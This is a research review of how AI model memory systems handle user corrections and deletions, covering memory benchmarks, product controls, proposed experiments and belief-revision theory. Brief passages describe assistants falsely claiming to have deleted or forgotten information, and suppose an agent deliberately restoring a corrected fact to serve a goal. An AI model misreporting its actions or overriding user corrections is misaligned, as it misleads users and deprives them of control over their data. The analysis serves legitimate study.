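When an old fact reappears after a user has corrected it, the agent may never have had the correction in its input, as in the lost update in Letta. It may have read the correction and garbled it. Or it may have recognised that the user had corrected the entry and written the old fact anyway. Only in the last case would the agent be restoring the old fact deliberately, and even then it might have a benign reason. For example, an agent with access to a doctor's letter might conclude that the parent was mistaken.

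None of the studies described here documents a model deliberately restoring a fact that a user had corrected. The location error in *KEEPER* looks like an ordinary mistake by a small model, since nothing in the episode suggests the agent gained anything from placing itself in the wrong room.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models failed to delete information on request even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Ohrimenko attributes this to later messages depending on earlier ones and carrying the same information, so that removing only the messages that match the request leaves the information in place. The false claim can therefore be explained without assuming any intention to keep the information, although a user who noticed it might well conclude that the assistant was lying.

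Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily, is the best-documented bias in these agents, and it should help a user who makes a correction. Mao and colleagues found that agents that went along with a dubious claim wrote it to memory 69 per cent of the time. The newest models in their tests were less compliant and challenged the claim in 28 per cent of first chats. That is an improvement when the user is wrong, but the benchmark does not test whether the same models also dispute corrections from users who are right.

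None of these experiments set out to detect whether models deliberately restore what a user has corrected, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it never happens. Researchers can't tell why a model wrote something from the stored text alone. They would at least need to know whether the correction was in the model's input at the time and whether the model had anything to gain from the old version.

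### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant an error in an agent's memory, correct it as a user would, and then run the agent for dozens of sessions and consolidation passes. The error should come from a natural misreading, like the one in the parent's case. Because Li and colleagues found that repetition strengthens an error, some agents should receive the correction immediately and others only after using the false entry several times.

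The experiment would need separate groups for users who correct the agent in chat, type over the entry, or delete it. Researchers should inspect the stored text straight after each correction, because the agent will never store some of them. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a request to forget something changed nothing in most of the memory systems it tested. Counting corrections that were never stored as lost in rewriting would make consolidation look worse than it is.

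Survival figures mean little without comparisons, because agents lose ordinary facts as well.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| True facts of similar length and age that nobody has corrected | How often the agent loses any fact |
| The parent's sentence, given as her first statement on the subject | Whether a sentence is more fragile because it replaced an error |
| The same error, left uncorrected | How long the error lasts without any objection |
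| A user who never mentions ADHD | How often the agent invents the fact |

The most informative comparison is between a correction and the same sentence given as a first statement. Because the wording is identical, any difference in survival must come from what came before the correction. If both survive equally often, the problem is forgetting in general, and better memory for everything would be easier to justify than special protection for corrections.

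Most sessions should have nothing to do with the corrected fact. A few should include something that could lead the agent to change it, such as the parent's joke about her "ADHD brain". Only half of the agents should keep access to the original chat, to distinguish errors introduced by rewriting from new misreadings of the chat.

After every pass, the researchers would save the whole memory and record whether the correction was intact, reworded with the same meaning, changed in meaning, replaced or missing. They would also record whether the false fact had returned anywhere else. *KEEPER* shows why they should check every pass, not just the last. An error can disappear and come back, and its absence does not mean the true statement is present. People who don't know which group a memory belongs to should check at least a sample of the labels.

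The results would give a loss rate for each pass, which would replace the invented 2 per cent. They would also show whether the rate falls as fragile corrections disappear or rises as the memory grows. By a standard calculation, about 190 corrections per group would be enough to distinguish between survival rates of 36 and 50 per cent after 50 passes. Each correction should have its own agent, because one bad rewrite of a shared memory could destroy many corrections at once.

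Researchers could also test whether agents restore a false fact deliberately. They would give some agents a goal that the false fact serves, such as selling planning tools for people with ADHD, and give others no such goal. Simple errors should be about equally common in both groups. If the false fact returned more often in the group with the goal, and the correction was in the agent's input each time, researchers would have reason to examine the model's reasoning for those writes.

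Outside researchers could do most of this experiment on Letta, where they can control how often the background agent runs. ChatGPT would be harder to test, because OpenAI describes no way for a user to start a round of dreaming, and 50 passes might take months. OpenAI could run the same experiment internally much faster.

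## Do corrected or deleted facts come back from old records?

Even if no rewrite damaged a correction, the old fact could return from the user's past chats. Most assistants keep these chats, and some reread them to decide what to remember.

### How a deleted entry returns

In the parent's case, the sequence would run like this:

1. She asks about the symptoms of ADHD. The application saves the chat, and the model writes "The user has ADHD" to memory.
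2. She finds the entry on the settings page and deletes it. The program removes the text from memory and leaves the chat alone.
3. A background process starts. The program gives the model the remaining entries and a batch of old chats, and asks it to note lasting facts about the user that memory lacks.
4. The model reads her question about symptoms. Memory contains nothing about ADHD, so the fact looks new.
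5. The model writes "The user has ADHD", and the program saves the entry with that day's date.

The model follows its instructions throughout, but the deletion left nothing in memory to show that it happened. A model that followed instructions more closely would therefore do the same.

The risk also depends on how she corrects the entry. If she types "I don't have ADHD" in a chat, that message joins the record, and the model may read it along with her question. If she types over the entry on the settings page, her correction exists only in memory, and nothing in her chats contradicts the misreading. If a later rewrite then loses her edit, the model can't recover it from the chat history.

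Any weekly plans that the assistant based on the error are in the chat history too, so a model may reread those as well.

A model that rarely misreads chats may still be likely to misread a chat it has already misread once. Suppose one chat in ten is ambiguous, and the model misreads half of the ambiguous chats and 1 per cent of the others. It then misreads about 6 per cent of all chats. But most of the chats it has misread once are ambiguous, so its chance of misreading one of those a second time is about 43 per cent. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. When a user deletes a false entry, the chat it came from is usually one that the model is prone to misread.

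True facts that a user wants deleted are even more likely to come back. Suppose the parent mentioned that her daughter was seeing a psychologist and later wanted no record of it. Any competent model that rereads the chat will find the fact. Better extraction should therefore bring back fewer mistakes but more of the true facts that users have deleted.

### What the companies say about old chats

In Anthropic's older memory design, the content of a deleted chat drops out of the daily summary within 24 hours, but in the current design, Claude's entries from that chat remain.

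When memory is a summary derived from chats, deleting a chat also removes its facts from the summary. But if a user edits the summary and keeps the chat, the next update may undo the edit. Memories stored as separate entries are less exposed to that problem, but a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete both the entry and the chat.

ChatGPT has features of both designs, and its documentation comes closest to describing the restoration of deleted facts. The "Delete and turn off memory" control deletes the information shown in the memory summary but keeps past chats. OpenAI says that if the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT "may create new remembered information from chats that remain in your history". A user who deletes the whole summary could therefore get part of it back by turning memory on again. OpenAI does not say whether the new memory would leave out facts the user had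 deleted.

For this reason, OpenAI's instructions for full removal cover every place where a fact appears, and "Don't mention this again" protects less than deletion.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini's Memory feature also refers to past chats in a user's activity and generates "personalised insights" from them. Users can correct or delete details in a memory summary, but to stop Gemini from using information in a past chat, they have to delete that chat. Google does not say whether Gemini can add a deleted detail to the summary again while the chat remains.

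OKDIARIO's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, a Spanish news article based on the companies' help pages, reports that Google also warns that telling Gemini to forget something does not always work well. The article says Google offered the memory summary only in English, to paying subscribers in the United States, so other users had no summary to correct.

Anthropic describes no process in Claude's current memory that rereads old chats to write new entries. If a user pauses memory, Claude does not later add the conversations from that period. If a user switches on sensitive topics, Claude saves nothing on those topics from earlier conversations.

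If the parent has switched on sensitive topics, the ADHD entry could come back through search. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, and a search about her daughter's school could bring the old question into a new conversation. Claude saves memory as it chats, and Anthropic does not say whether Claude can save something it found in a search. The parent can turn search off separately.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
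|---|---|---|---|
| What a correction changes | The summary or a saved memory | The memory summary | The topic, for all later conversations |
| What deleting an entry changes | The entry no longer shapes answers | The detail leaves the summary | The topic leaves memory |
| What is left after that | Chats, files and data in connected apps | Chats, for 18 months by default, and data in connected apps | Chats, which Claude can search on paid plans |
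| What deleting the chat changes | That source goes, but a saved memory made from it can remain | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers | The chat goes, but entries made from it stay |

In organisations that use Claude, an old entry can also reappear without Claude rereading old records. In August, Anthropic told owners that turning memory off would immediately delete every member's entries. In newer instructions, it says that the entries remain, that members cannot view or delete them while memory is off, and that Claude can use them again if an owner turns it back on. An error that an employee assumed was deleted could therefore return months later.

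### What users have reported

The help pages show that ChatGPT can draw on old chats after a user has deleted its memory, but not that a particular deleted fact has come back. Most published complaints are about related problems.

*I moved on but Gemini still can't forget my ex girlfriend* (2026) attributes the problem in its title to material that Gemini can read in connected apps such as Gmail, Photos and Calendar. If so, Gemini could keep mentioning the ex-girlfriend because it is still using those source records, without ever having restored a deleted entry.

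*ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, concerns a deletion that did not happen. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley, who used to work at the search company You.com, says that users of its assistant had to clear all memories through the settings page and could not do so by asking the assistant. A false assurance from the model therefore could not replace a real deletion. This design would not stop a later process from reading an old chat and saving the deleted fact again.

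An ordinary user would have trouble telling from an answer alone whether a corrected or deleted fact had come back from an old record. If the parent's next weekly plan again assumes that she has attention difficulties, the assumption could have several causes.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The system never deleted the entry | Look at the stored entries straight after the deletion |
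| The deletion has not taken effect yet | Wait and check again |
| The assistant read the old chat directly, without a memory entry | Turn off its access to past chats and repeat the question |
| The model made a new guess from a recent conversation | Look for anything recent that could have suggested ADHD |
| The system restored the entry from an old record | Compare dated copies of memory that show the entry gone and then back, with no new mention in between |

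Google warns that Gemini's behaviour may not change until days after a user deletes an email or photo from a connected app. OpenAI also says that deletions and memory updates can take time. Checking whether an entry is gone is less reliable in ChatGPT, because its memory summary may be incomplete.

The case that these products bring back corrected or deleted facts therefore rests mainly on how they work. It is strongest for ChatGPT, plausible for Gemini and weaker for Claude. Research agents' results on After-DeleteBench, the deletion benchmark described earlier, would not show how often this happens in any of the three.

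### Deleting the source

The surest remedy is to delete every record that contains the fact, but the user can lose a lot of other material. The parent's chat about symptoms may also contain advice on talking to the teacher and questions to ask a doctor. In Gemini, deleting a chat also deletes anything the user created in it, such as documents and apps made with Canvas, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. If the parent corrected the assistant in the same chat, she would lose that message too.

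She also has to find all the records. The weekly plans may repeat the error, and the teacher's email may be in a connected account. Disconnecting Gmail would stop ChatGPT from reading the email in future, but past conversations that used it would remain. Google similarly warns that deleting data in a connected app does not delete it from Gemini's activity.

Automatic deletion takes less effort. Gemini users can shorten the default period from 18 months to three, which limits how long an old chat can serve as a source, but they lose all their other chats on the same schedule. Deletion also does not fully protect privacy, because Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years. Google disconnects those copies from the user's account, so they are an unlikely source for a restored entry.

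### Tracing an entry to its source

A system could spare the user this search by linking each entry to the messages it came from. When the parent deleted the entry, the system would exclude those messages from later extraction. She could still keep and read the chat, but the memory process would skip the question about symptoms.

When ChatGPT's memory feature launched, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT can now show sources below an answer, including past chats, files and emails, and may let the user delete a chat or mark a source as not relevant. This helps the parent find the chat behind a bad weekly plan, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out some of what shaped the answer. OpenAI also does not say whether marking a chat as not relevant keeps it out of future memory.

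It is hard to link memory entries accurately to their source chats when a model draws on many chats. If a consolidation pass reads 200 chats, the program could link every resulting entry to all 200, but deleting one entry would then exclude far too many chats. The model could instead name the messages it relied on, but it might miss some. The same fact may also appear in a chat that wasn't used for the entry, and that chat would remain available after the known sources were excluded.

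Existing controls for keeping a chat out of memory work mainly if users set them in advance. Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message. ChatGPT does not personalise regular chats using messages sent while a chat is locked. Locking does not remove what ChatGPT has already remembered, and after a permanent unlock ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for memory. Neither control helps a parent who discovers the mistake weeks later, unless she deletes the chat.

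### Deletion markers

A deletion marker is a stored note that a fact was withdrawn. Before saving a new entry, the program checks it against the user's markers and rejects it if it matches one. Unlike a link to a source, a marker can block the fact wherever it comes from, including an email the system first reads a year later.

A correction such as "The user does not have ADHD" already works somewhat like a marker while it remains in memory. A deletion leaves no such sentence, so the system needs a separate note to record it.

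That note may do little harm when the user is correcting a mistake, but it harms privacy more when the user is deleting something true. A note that reads "Do not record that the user's daughter sees a psychologist" preserves the information the parent wanted deleted. It could appear in a data export or a leak, and it would have to remain for as long as any source from which the fact could return.

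The program should also keep such a marker out of the assistant's ordinary input, since an assistant that reads it in every conversation might mention the subject. A separate check can read the marker only when the system saves an entry, but the company still stores the text. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" presumably also needs some record of the subject, though OpenAI does not explain how it stores the request.

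### A marker without the content

A program can store a marker without readable text by using a hash, a short code it computes from the text. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text.

The marker would miss a reworded version of the fact, because "The user has ADHD" and "The user has attention deficit disorder" produce different codes. The program could first convert each fact to a standard form, such as "user, diagnosis, ADHD", but a model would have to choose the same form every time. P-Mem's trouble filing related facts together suggests that a model often would not.

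A hashed value is also easy to guess when there are few possibilities. Anyone with the hash and a list of several thousand medical conditions could hash each condition and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this if only the markers leak, but the company holds the key and could still test guesses.

Any marker used to recognise and block a fact has some version of this problem. The program has to respond differently when the fact appears, so anyone who can run the program can test guesses and watch the response. The marker can hide the fact from a casual reader, but it cannot prevent the program's operator from confirming a guess.

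Other markers avoid this because they block a source, a period or a whole subject instead of a particular fact.

| What the marker stores | What it blocks | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in words | The fact in most wordings, if a model makes the comparison | The fact itself |
| A hash with a secret key | The fact in one standard form | Whether a guess is right, to anyone with the key |
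| A numerical representation of the meaning | Similar statements, including some that are harmless | The approximate subject, and support for a close guess |
| A category, such as health | Everything in that category | That the user wants nothing stored about it |
| The location of a source message | New entries from that message | Where the fact appeared, while the message exists |
| A date | New entries from anything older | When the user cleared memory |

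Anthropic's controls come close to the category and date markers. A user can block health entries without naming a condition by leaving sensitive topics turned off, and Claude does not retroactively save earlier material, which works like a date marker. Both controls are imprecise, though. If the parent wanted Claude to remember her own asthma, a block on health topics would exclude that too.

### Measuring how often facts return

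A direct test would compare two groups of accounts. In both, researchers would create the same memory entry through an ordinary conversation, delete the entry, and confirm that it was gone. They would then delete the original chat in only one group, and would not mention the subject again in either.

If the entry returned in 30 of 300 accounts that kept the old chat and in 3 of 300 that did not, the chat would account for a difference of 9 percentage points. The second group is needed because a model can guess the same entry from unrelated information. If the entry returned in none of 300 accounts, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate over the period was below about 1 per cent.

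The test should include both true and false facts, because the model has to repeat a mistake to restore a false one. It should also vary how many chats contain the fact. Researchers would need to report how long they waited, since the rate over one week is weak evidence of the rate over a year.

Outsiders could test whether deleted facts come back in ChatGPT by turning memory off with the delete control and then turning it on again. OpenAI says ChatGPT may then build new memory from old chats, so this test might produce results sooner than waiting for an ordinary background update. It would show what happens after a user clears the whole summary, which may differ from what happens after a user deletes a single entry.

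OpenAI could also measure how often deleted memories are restored for real users. It may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and it could compare new entries with these logs. Staff would have to check a sample of matches to see whether the user had raised the subject again, and the count would miss anything that returned after the logs expired. If the program made the same comparison before saving an entry, the log would also serve as a deletion marker until it expired.

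## Do assistants act on a correction when the old version is also stored?

When a store keeps every version of a fact, the model may have to choose between them each time it answers. For example, if the parent asks for a weekly plan and the search returns both "The user has ADHD" and "The user's daughter may have ADHD; the user does not", the model has to pick one for that plan and again for the next week's.

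Suppose the assistant chooses between the two versions for each weekly plan and picks the correction 95 per cent of the time. Over 20 plans, a parent gets one bad plan on average, and about 64 per cent of parents get at least one. If the assistant instead chooses only once, when it stores the correction, and is right equally often, 95 out of 100 parents get 20 good plans and five get 20 bad ones. The average number of bad plans is the same, but a parent whose plans are all wrong will probably notice, while one who gets a bad plan every few months may never connect it with memory.

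### Adding one outdated statement

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small open models use a newer fact when the outdated one is also present. Its benchmark consists of numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The prompt explained that newer statements replace older ones. For each of 74 questions, the model first received the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one and asked again.

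Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly when the other statements were unrelated. With the outdated statement present, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

The test was harder than the parent's case in one way, because the models' training often favoured the wrong answer. Many of the outdated statements were true in the real world and the newer ones were invented, whereas no model has learned about the parent's health in training. The larger model also did much better, and the models behind commercial assistants are probably more capable than either. Still, both models sometimes failed to follow the clear rule the prompt gave them for choosing between the statements.

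When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent, even though the retrieved text always included the newest statement.

### Evidence that systems could find but did not use

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed individual facts through long chat histories. The benchmark has 635 facts about 20 users, plus 200 items for questions about things the users never mentioned or that contradict what they said. The researchers questioned each system at eight points as the history grew, asking what was true now, what had been true earlier and how the fact had changed. They tested 13 configurations: three models that read the history directly, four systems that search it, and six that build a separate memory, including Mem0.

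Accuracy fell as the facts aged. HippoRAG-v2, which searches a graph of linked facts, had the best late score on current facts, at 45.4 per cent, down from 69.7 per cent early on. On questions about how a fact had changed, no system scored above 19.8 per cent at the end. Keeping old versions is supposed to make such questions answerable, so this result weakens one argument for keeping them.

Early in the histories, 12 of the 13 configurations did better on the current state of a fact than on an earlier one. By the end, nine did better on the earlier state. Performance on old versions may therefore decline less than performance on new ones as chats accumulate. The averages include facts that never changed, though, so the shift could have another cause.

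The study's main claim is that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. For a sample of 300 questions, the researchers checked whether a simple search could find the chat session containing the answer. The search missed the session in 21 cases. In 220 cases it found the session but the system answered incorrectly, and in the other 59 the system answered correctly. When the researchers gave a model the relevant evidence directly, it correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the questions that each of the 13 configurations had failed.

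The ratio probably overstates how often a model ignores a correction it can see. The search can find the right session without the right sentence reaching the model. Long and colleagues also used the same search to judge every configuration, so a failure by Mem0 could count as unused evidence even if Mem0 had never extracted the fact. They treat the ratio as directional, since another search method would change it. There is stronger support for the finding that models usually answer correctly when given only the relevant evidence.

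*MemTrace* also includes questions with a false premise. The three models that read the history directly corrected the premise in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. Mem0 did so in 14.6 per cent and declined to answer in 82.5 per cent. The answering model used with Mem0 corrected 76.7 per cent when it received keyword search results from the original chats instead, so most of the difference came from what each system passed to it. Declining to answer avoids repeating the error, but it doesn't give the user the help they asked for.

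### Scoring the use of outdated facts

An answer can include every current fact and still rely on an outdated one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark designed to detect this. It simulates ten people with different professions over a week, a month and a quarter. A program scheduled changes to each person's preferences, activities and goals, and language models turned those events into chats. In the quarterly version, each person averaged 1,991 chat sessions and about 1,170 changes to memory, of which 63 per cent were additions, 18 per cent updates and 19 per cent deletions.

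Each question comes with a list of facts the answer should include and a list of outdated or withdrawn facts it should leave out. The score is

max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*)),

where *P* is the share of required facts in the answer, *F* is the share of outdated facts it leaves out, and *λ* is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts on both lists.

Suppose a good weekly plan for the parent has to reflect three current facts and avoid one outdated fact, that she has ADHD. Then *λ* is 0.25, and a plan that uses all three current facts but still assumes she has ADHD scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The penalty is mild, so a plan can score fairly high and still contain the mistake she tried to correct.

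Uddin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-32B, giving each model as much of the history as it could accept. They also tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, all with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The tasks were recalling facts, reasoning about them and making recommendations, with a combined maximum score of 300 points.

The memory systems lost an average of 18.2 points for using outdated facts in the weekly version and 29.5 in the quarterly one. Their scores before the penalty also fell, so the share they lost rose from about an eighth to more than a quarter. For the four models without a memory system, answering without extra reasoning, the average penalty fell from 32.6 points in the weekly version to 17.8 in the quarterly one. This was because the longer histories no longer fitted in their input and the models missed relevant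 information, not because they had become better at ignoring old facts.

The researchers also read 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best memory system on each task. Outdated memory caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. In one, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system suggested a historical biography. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors.

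This seems to conflict with the ten-to-one ratio in *MemTrace*, but the questions differ. Questions in the quarterly version of Memora draw on 28 sessions on average, so a search has many more chances to miss something. The parent's request for a weekly plan is most like a recommendation, where outdated facts did the most damage.

### Questions that assume the old fact

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can recognise a fact as outdated and still act on it. It uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is outdated. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later reports a broken leg.

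The researchers tested each scenario with three kinds of prompt. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A loaded question assumes that they do and asks for a bike maintenance plan. An ordinary request asks for a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

The table shows how often some of the systems accounted for the change when both remarks were about the same fact. In one such scenario, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

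| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 1.0% | 22.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92 per cent of cases when asked directly, but answered most of the loaded questions as if the outdated assumption were still true. It did worse when it had to infer that a change in one fact affected another, as with the leg and the bike. It scored 69 per cent on direct questions of this kind, 14 per cent on loaded ones and 55 per cent on ordinary requests.

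*STALE*, *MemTrace* and Memora's paper all cite the 2025 description of Mem0, so their Mem0 scores may not apply to its newer design, which only adds entries.

LightMem, another memory system, can answer from an old remark even when its search also finds the new one. For loaded questions, which repeat the substance of the old remark, its search returned the new remark in 77.5 per cent of cases, but the answer was wrong in 99 per cent of those. The old remark ranked first in 84.5 per cent of searches and the new one in 7.5 per cent. A search by similarity will tend to favour the old remark because the question resembles it.

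The parent is unlikely to tell the assistant that she has ADHD, but might ask for "the usual short blocks", which the assistant introduced because of the error. That request is based on the old diagnosis without mentioning it, so the model has to infer that the correction also removed the reason for the blocks.

Her correction should still be easier to apply than the changes in *STALE*, which excludes every scenario in which the user explicitly takes back the old fact. The much higher scores on false premises in *MemTrace* also suggest this, but there the false premise seems to have come only from the question, with no older entry to support it. None of these studies combines an explicit correction, a stored error and a question that assumes the error.

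### A true fact that keeps coming up

Software engineer Brian Del Rosario's chatbot, by contrast, had taken in the new fact of his divorce but kept returning to it in too many contexts. Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT.

Hindustan Times reports another example besides his divorce. He had told the chatbot that he was trying to lose weight, and it brought this up when he asked for restaurants on a trip, where he had not planned to keep to his diet.

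Both facts were true and current, so marking one version as current would not have helped him. He needed a limit on where the chatbot used them. The divorce mattered for deciding who would be on a family trip, but he didn't want the chatbot to use it to explain a bad day at work. The scoring in *STALE* and Memora would probably miss this problem, since it checks for outdated facts, not for current facts used in the wrong place. A reply that linked his workload to the divorce could even earn credit for reflecting his new situation.

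The same could happen to the parent's correction, which contains a sensitive remark about her daughter. If the assistant reads the correction in every conversation, it might answer a request for holiday ideas with advice about travelling with a child who has attention difficulties. Storing only "The user does not have ADHD" would reduce this risk but lose the explanation for the parent's original question.

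Del Rosario eventually used separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. He still liked that a chatbot knew his children needed car seats on a road trip. This setup limits what each chatbot can bring up, but he has to sort his conversations himself.

### Showing the model only the current version

Storing every version need not leave the model with competing entries, because the system can mark one as current and show the model only that one.

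In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps every version of a fact and records which one is active. When versions conflict, the system selects the latest and passes it to the model. On the benchmark of numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues used, this raised F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one, by 17 to 24 points over an ordinary search in five representative settings.

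Other systems make the choice in the background. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a process that archives the older of two conflicting memories, links it to its replacement and leaves it out of later searches. The archive can still be useful because an outdated memory may remain valid as a historical record (*PACMI*, 2026).

A less drastic approach leaves both versions in the search results but splits the model's task in two. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had a model list every retrieved statement that matched the question, then had a program choose the newest. Accuracy on the numbered statements rose from 67.2 to 78.0 per cent. It was still 76.0 per cent when a model made the final choice, so most of the gain probably came from listing the candidates first.

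The method didn't help with chat histories. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, it got 26 right, while a model that answered directly from the same kind of search got 29. The difference is too small to show that the method does harm, but the result suggests that its success with numbered statements may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

Chao and colleagues tested a more thorough version of the idea in a prototype called CUPMEM. When new information arrives, a model marks each affected entry as active, outdated, replaced or unresolved. The assistant then bases its answers on the active entries. With GPT-4o-mini, the overall score on *STALE* rose from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. On loaded questions about the same fact, the score rose from zero to 78 per cent.

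The prototype did much worse on ordinary requests, scoring 32 per cent when the change concerned the same fact and 43 per cent when it affected another. These requests most resemble the parent's weekly plan. Even after the system has separated current entries from outdated ones, the assistant may not apply the current entry when nothing in the request points to it.

### Choosing before the question arrives

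A system that shows the model only one version has to choose that version before answering. If it chooses when it stores new information or during background consolidation, much of the original argument for keeping every version no longer applies. A system that marks one version as current has to make the choice that Mem0 no longer has its model make, and it can make the same mistakes.

If such a system takes the parent's joke about her "ADHD brain" literally, it will hide her correction from the model. Her next plan will then be as wrong as if the agent had deleted the correction, even though it is still stored.

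Choosing between versions early has the advantage of consistency. Qin and Lu observe that a system that reads all the versions for every question "re-litigates every query", while a stored decision is made only once. But early choices can also lose information, as they did in P-Mem's chat tests. Patel (2026) found in *Supersede* that agents answered questions about changed facts less accurately when they relied on a limited memory they maintained themselves than when they had the full conversation.

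Whether an assistant acts on a correction also depends on how the system chooses between the stored versions. *LatticeMind* (2026), a memory design for groups of agents, compares the evidence for each version as well as its date. MemTxn uses only the date, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish which version is true.

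## What a precedence rule for user edits would say

A precedence rule decides which version of a fact wins when two conflict. The simplest rule is that the newest version wins, but it fails the parent whenever a process rereads her old question about ADHD symptoms and writes a memory newer than her correction. If user edits always win, her correction survives the reread, but it also stays after she tells the assistant that a doctor has diagnosed her. A workable rule has to keep the correction in the first case and replace it in the second. Logicians and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models had memory.

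### Accepting whatever is new

The standard theory of belief revision takes its name, AGM, from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). It represents what someone believes as a set of statements, *K*, which also contains everything that follows from them. Revising *K* by a new statement *p* takes two steps:

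*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

The step in brackets removes just enough old beliefs that the set no longer implies that *p* is false. The other step adds *p* and its consequences. Under the theory's success postulate, the revised set always contains the new information, *p*.

When the parent says that she doesn't have ADHD, *p* is her correction. The theory removes "The user has ADHD", however much evidence the assistant had for it, and adds her statement. But the success postulate applies equally to the next input. If the agent later extracts "The user has ADHD" from her joke about her "ADHD brain", *p* is now the error, and it replaces her correction. AGM can rank beliefs by how firmly someone holds them, but the ranking only determines which old beliefs are removed when *p* is added. Since *p* is always accepted, ranking her correction highly would not protect it from a later input that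 contradicts it.

AGM also keeps no record of the reasons for a belief. The assistant inferred the entry about short task blocks from the false diagnosis, but the entry doesn't contradict the parent's correction, so it can stay after the diagnosis is removed.

The theory describes someone learning more about a world that stays the same. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that changes in the world need different rules. This is essentially the distinction between a correction and an update.

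### Turning new information away

Later theories, which logicians call non-prioritised, dropped the success postulate, so new information no longer has automatic priority. In Makinson's *Screened Revision* (1997), the believer has a core of protected beliefs. The believer accepts a new statement if it is consistent with the core, and otherwise changes nothing.

A memory system could treat user corrections as the core. It would then reject "The user has ADHD" whether the agent drew it from the old chat, the joke or an email. But if the parent reports a real diagnosis, the agent would extract the identical statement and the system would reject that too. No test of the statement alone can separate these cases, because they differ in where the statement came from.

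### Keeping the reasons for a belief

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores beliefs along with the reasons for them. A belief is "in", meaning that the program currently accepts it, if it has at least one valid justification, and "out" otherwise. A justification can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. When one belief changes, the program follows the justifications to work out which other beliefs still hold.

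The parent's memory might contain these justifications:

| Belief | Condition for being "in" |
|---|---|
| The user has ADHD | She asked about the symptoms, and she has not denied having ADHD |
| The user needs short task blocks | "The user has ADHD" is in |

When the parent corrects the assistant, the program accepts her denial and no longer accepts the diagnosis or the entry about short blocks, which depended on it. If she had also said that she likes short blocks, that entry would have a second justification and would stay. Rereading her old question doesn't restore the diagnosis, because the program already has that justification, and it fails for as long as her denial stands.

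This comes closest to what a corrected entry needs, but it has two gaps. Doyle's program relies on a separate problem-solving program to supply the reasons. In agent memory that would be a language model, which can give a reason it didn't use or leave out one it did. The justifications also don't determine whether the user or the agent takes precedence when they disagree.

### An illustrative rule

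The rule that follows combines a protected core with a record of reasons. It is an illustration and does not come from any product.

Each entry stores five things. For the parent's correction, they would be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | "The user's daughter may have ADHD; the user does not." |
| Author | The user |
| Evidence | Her edit on the settings page |
| Date of evidence | 3 March |
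| Status | Current |

The old entry stays in the store, marked "wrong", with the agent recorded as its author and her question of 10 January as its evidence. The program keeps it out of the assistant's input. If she had deleted the entry, the store would need a deletion marker in its place.

The agent may do what it likes with its own entries, provided that the result doesn't contradict one of the user's. When a write would replace, reword or contradict an entry whose author is the user, the program applies three tests:

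1. If the write rests on something the user said after the correction, it replaces the entry.
2. If the write rests only on evidence that the user has already rejected, such as the message behind the "wrong" entry, the program discards it without asking.
3. In all other cases, the program stores the write with the status "proposed", keeps it out of the assistant's input, and asks the user.

For a write to "rest on" a later message, that message has to be enough by itself to support it. Otherwise, an agent could cite the parent's old question together with an April message about the dentist, and its most recent evidence would be later than her correction. A program could check whether the later evidence is enough by repeating the extraction with only the user's messages since 3 March in the model's input. If the model no longer extracts the fact, the write depended on older material. The check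 requires an extra model call, but only for writes that conflict with something the user wrote.

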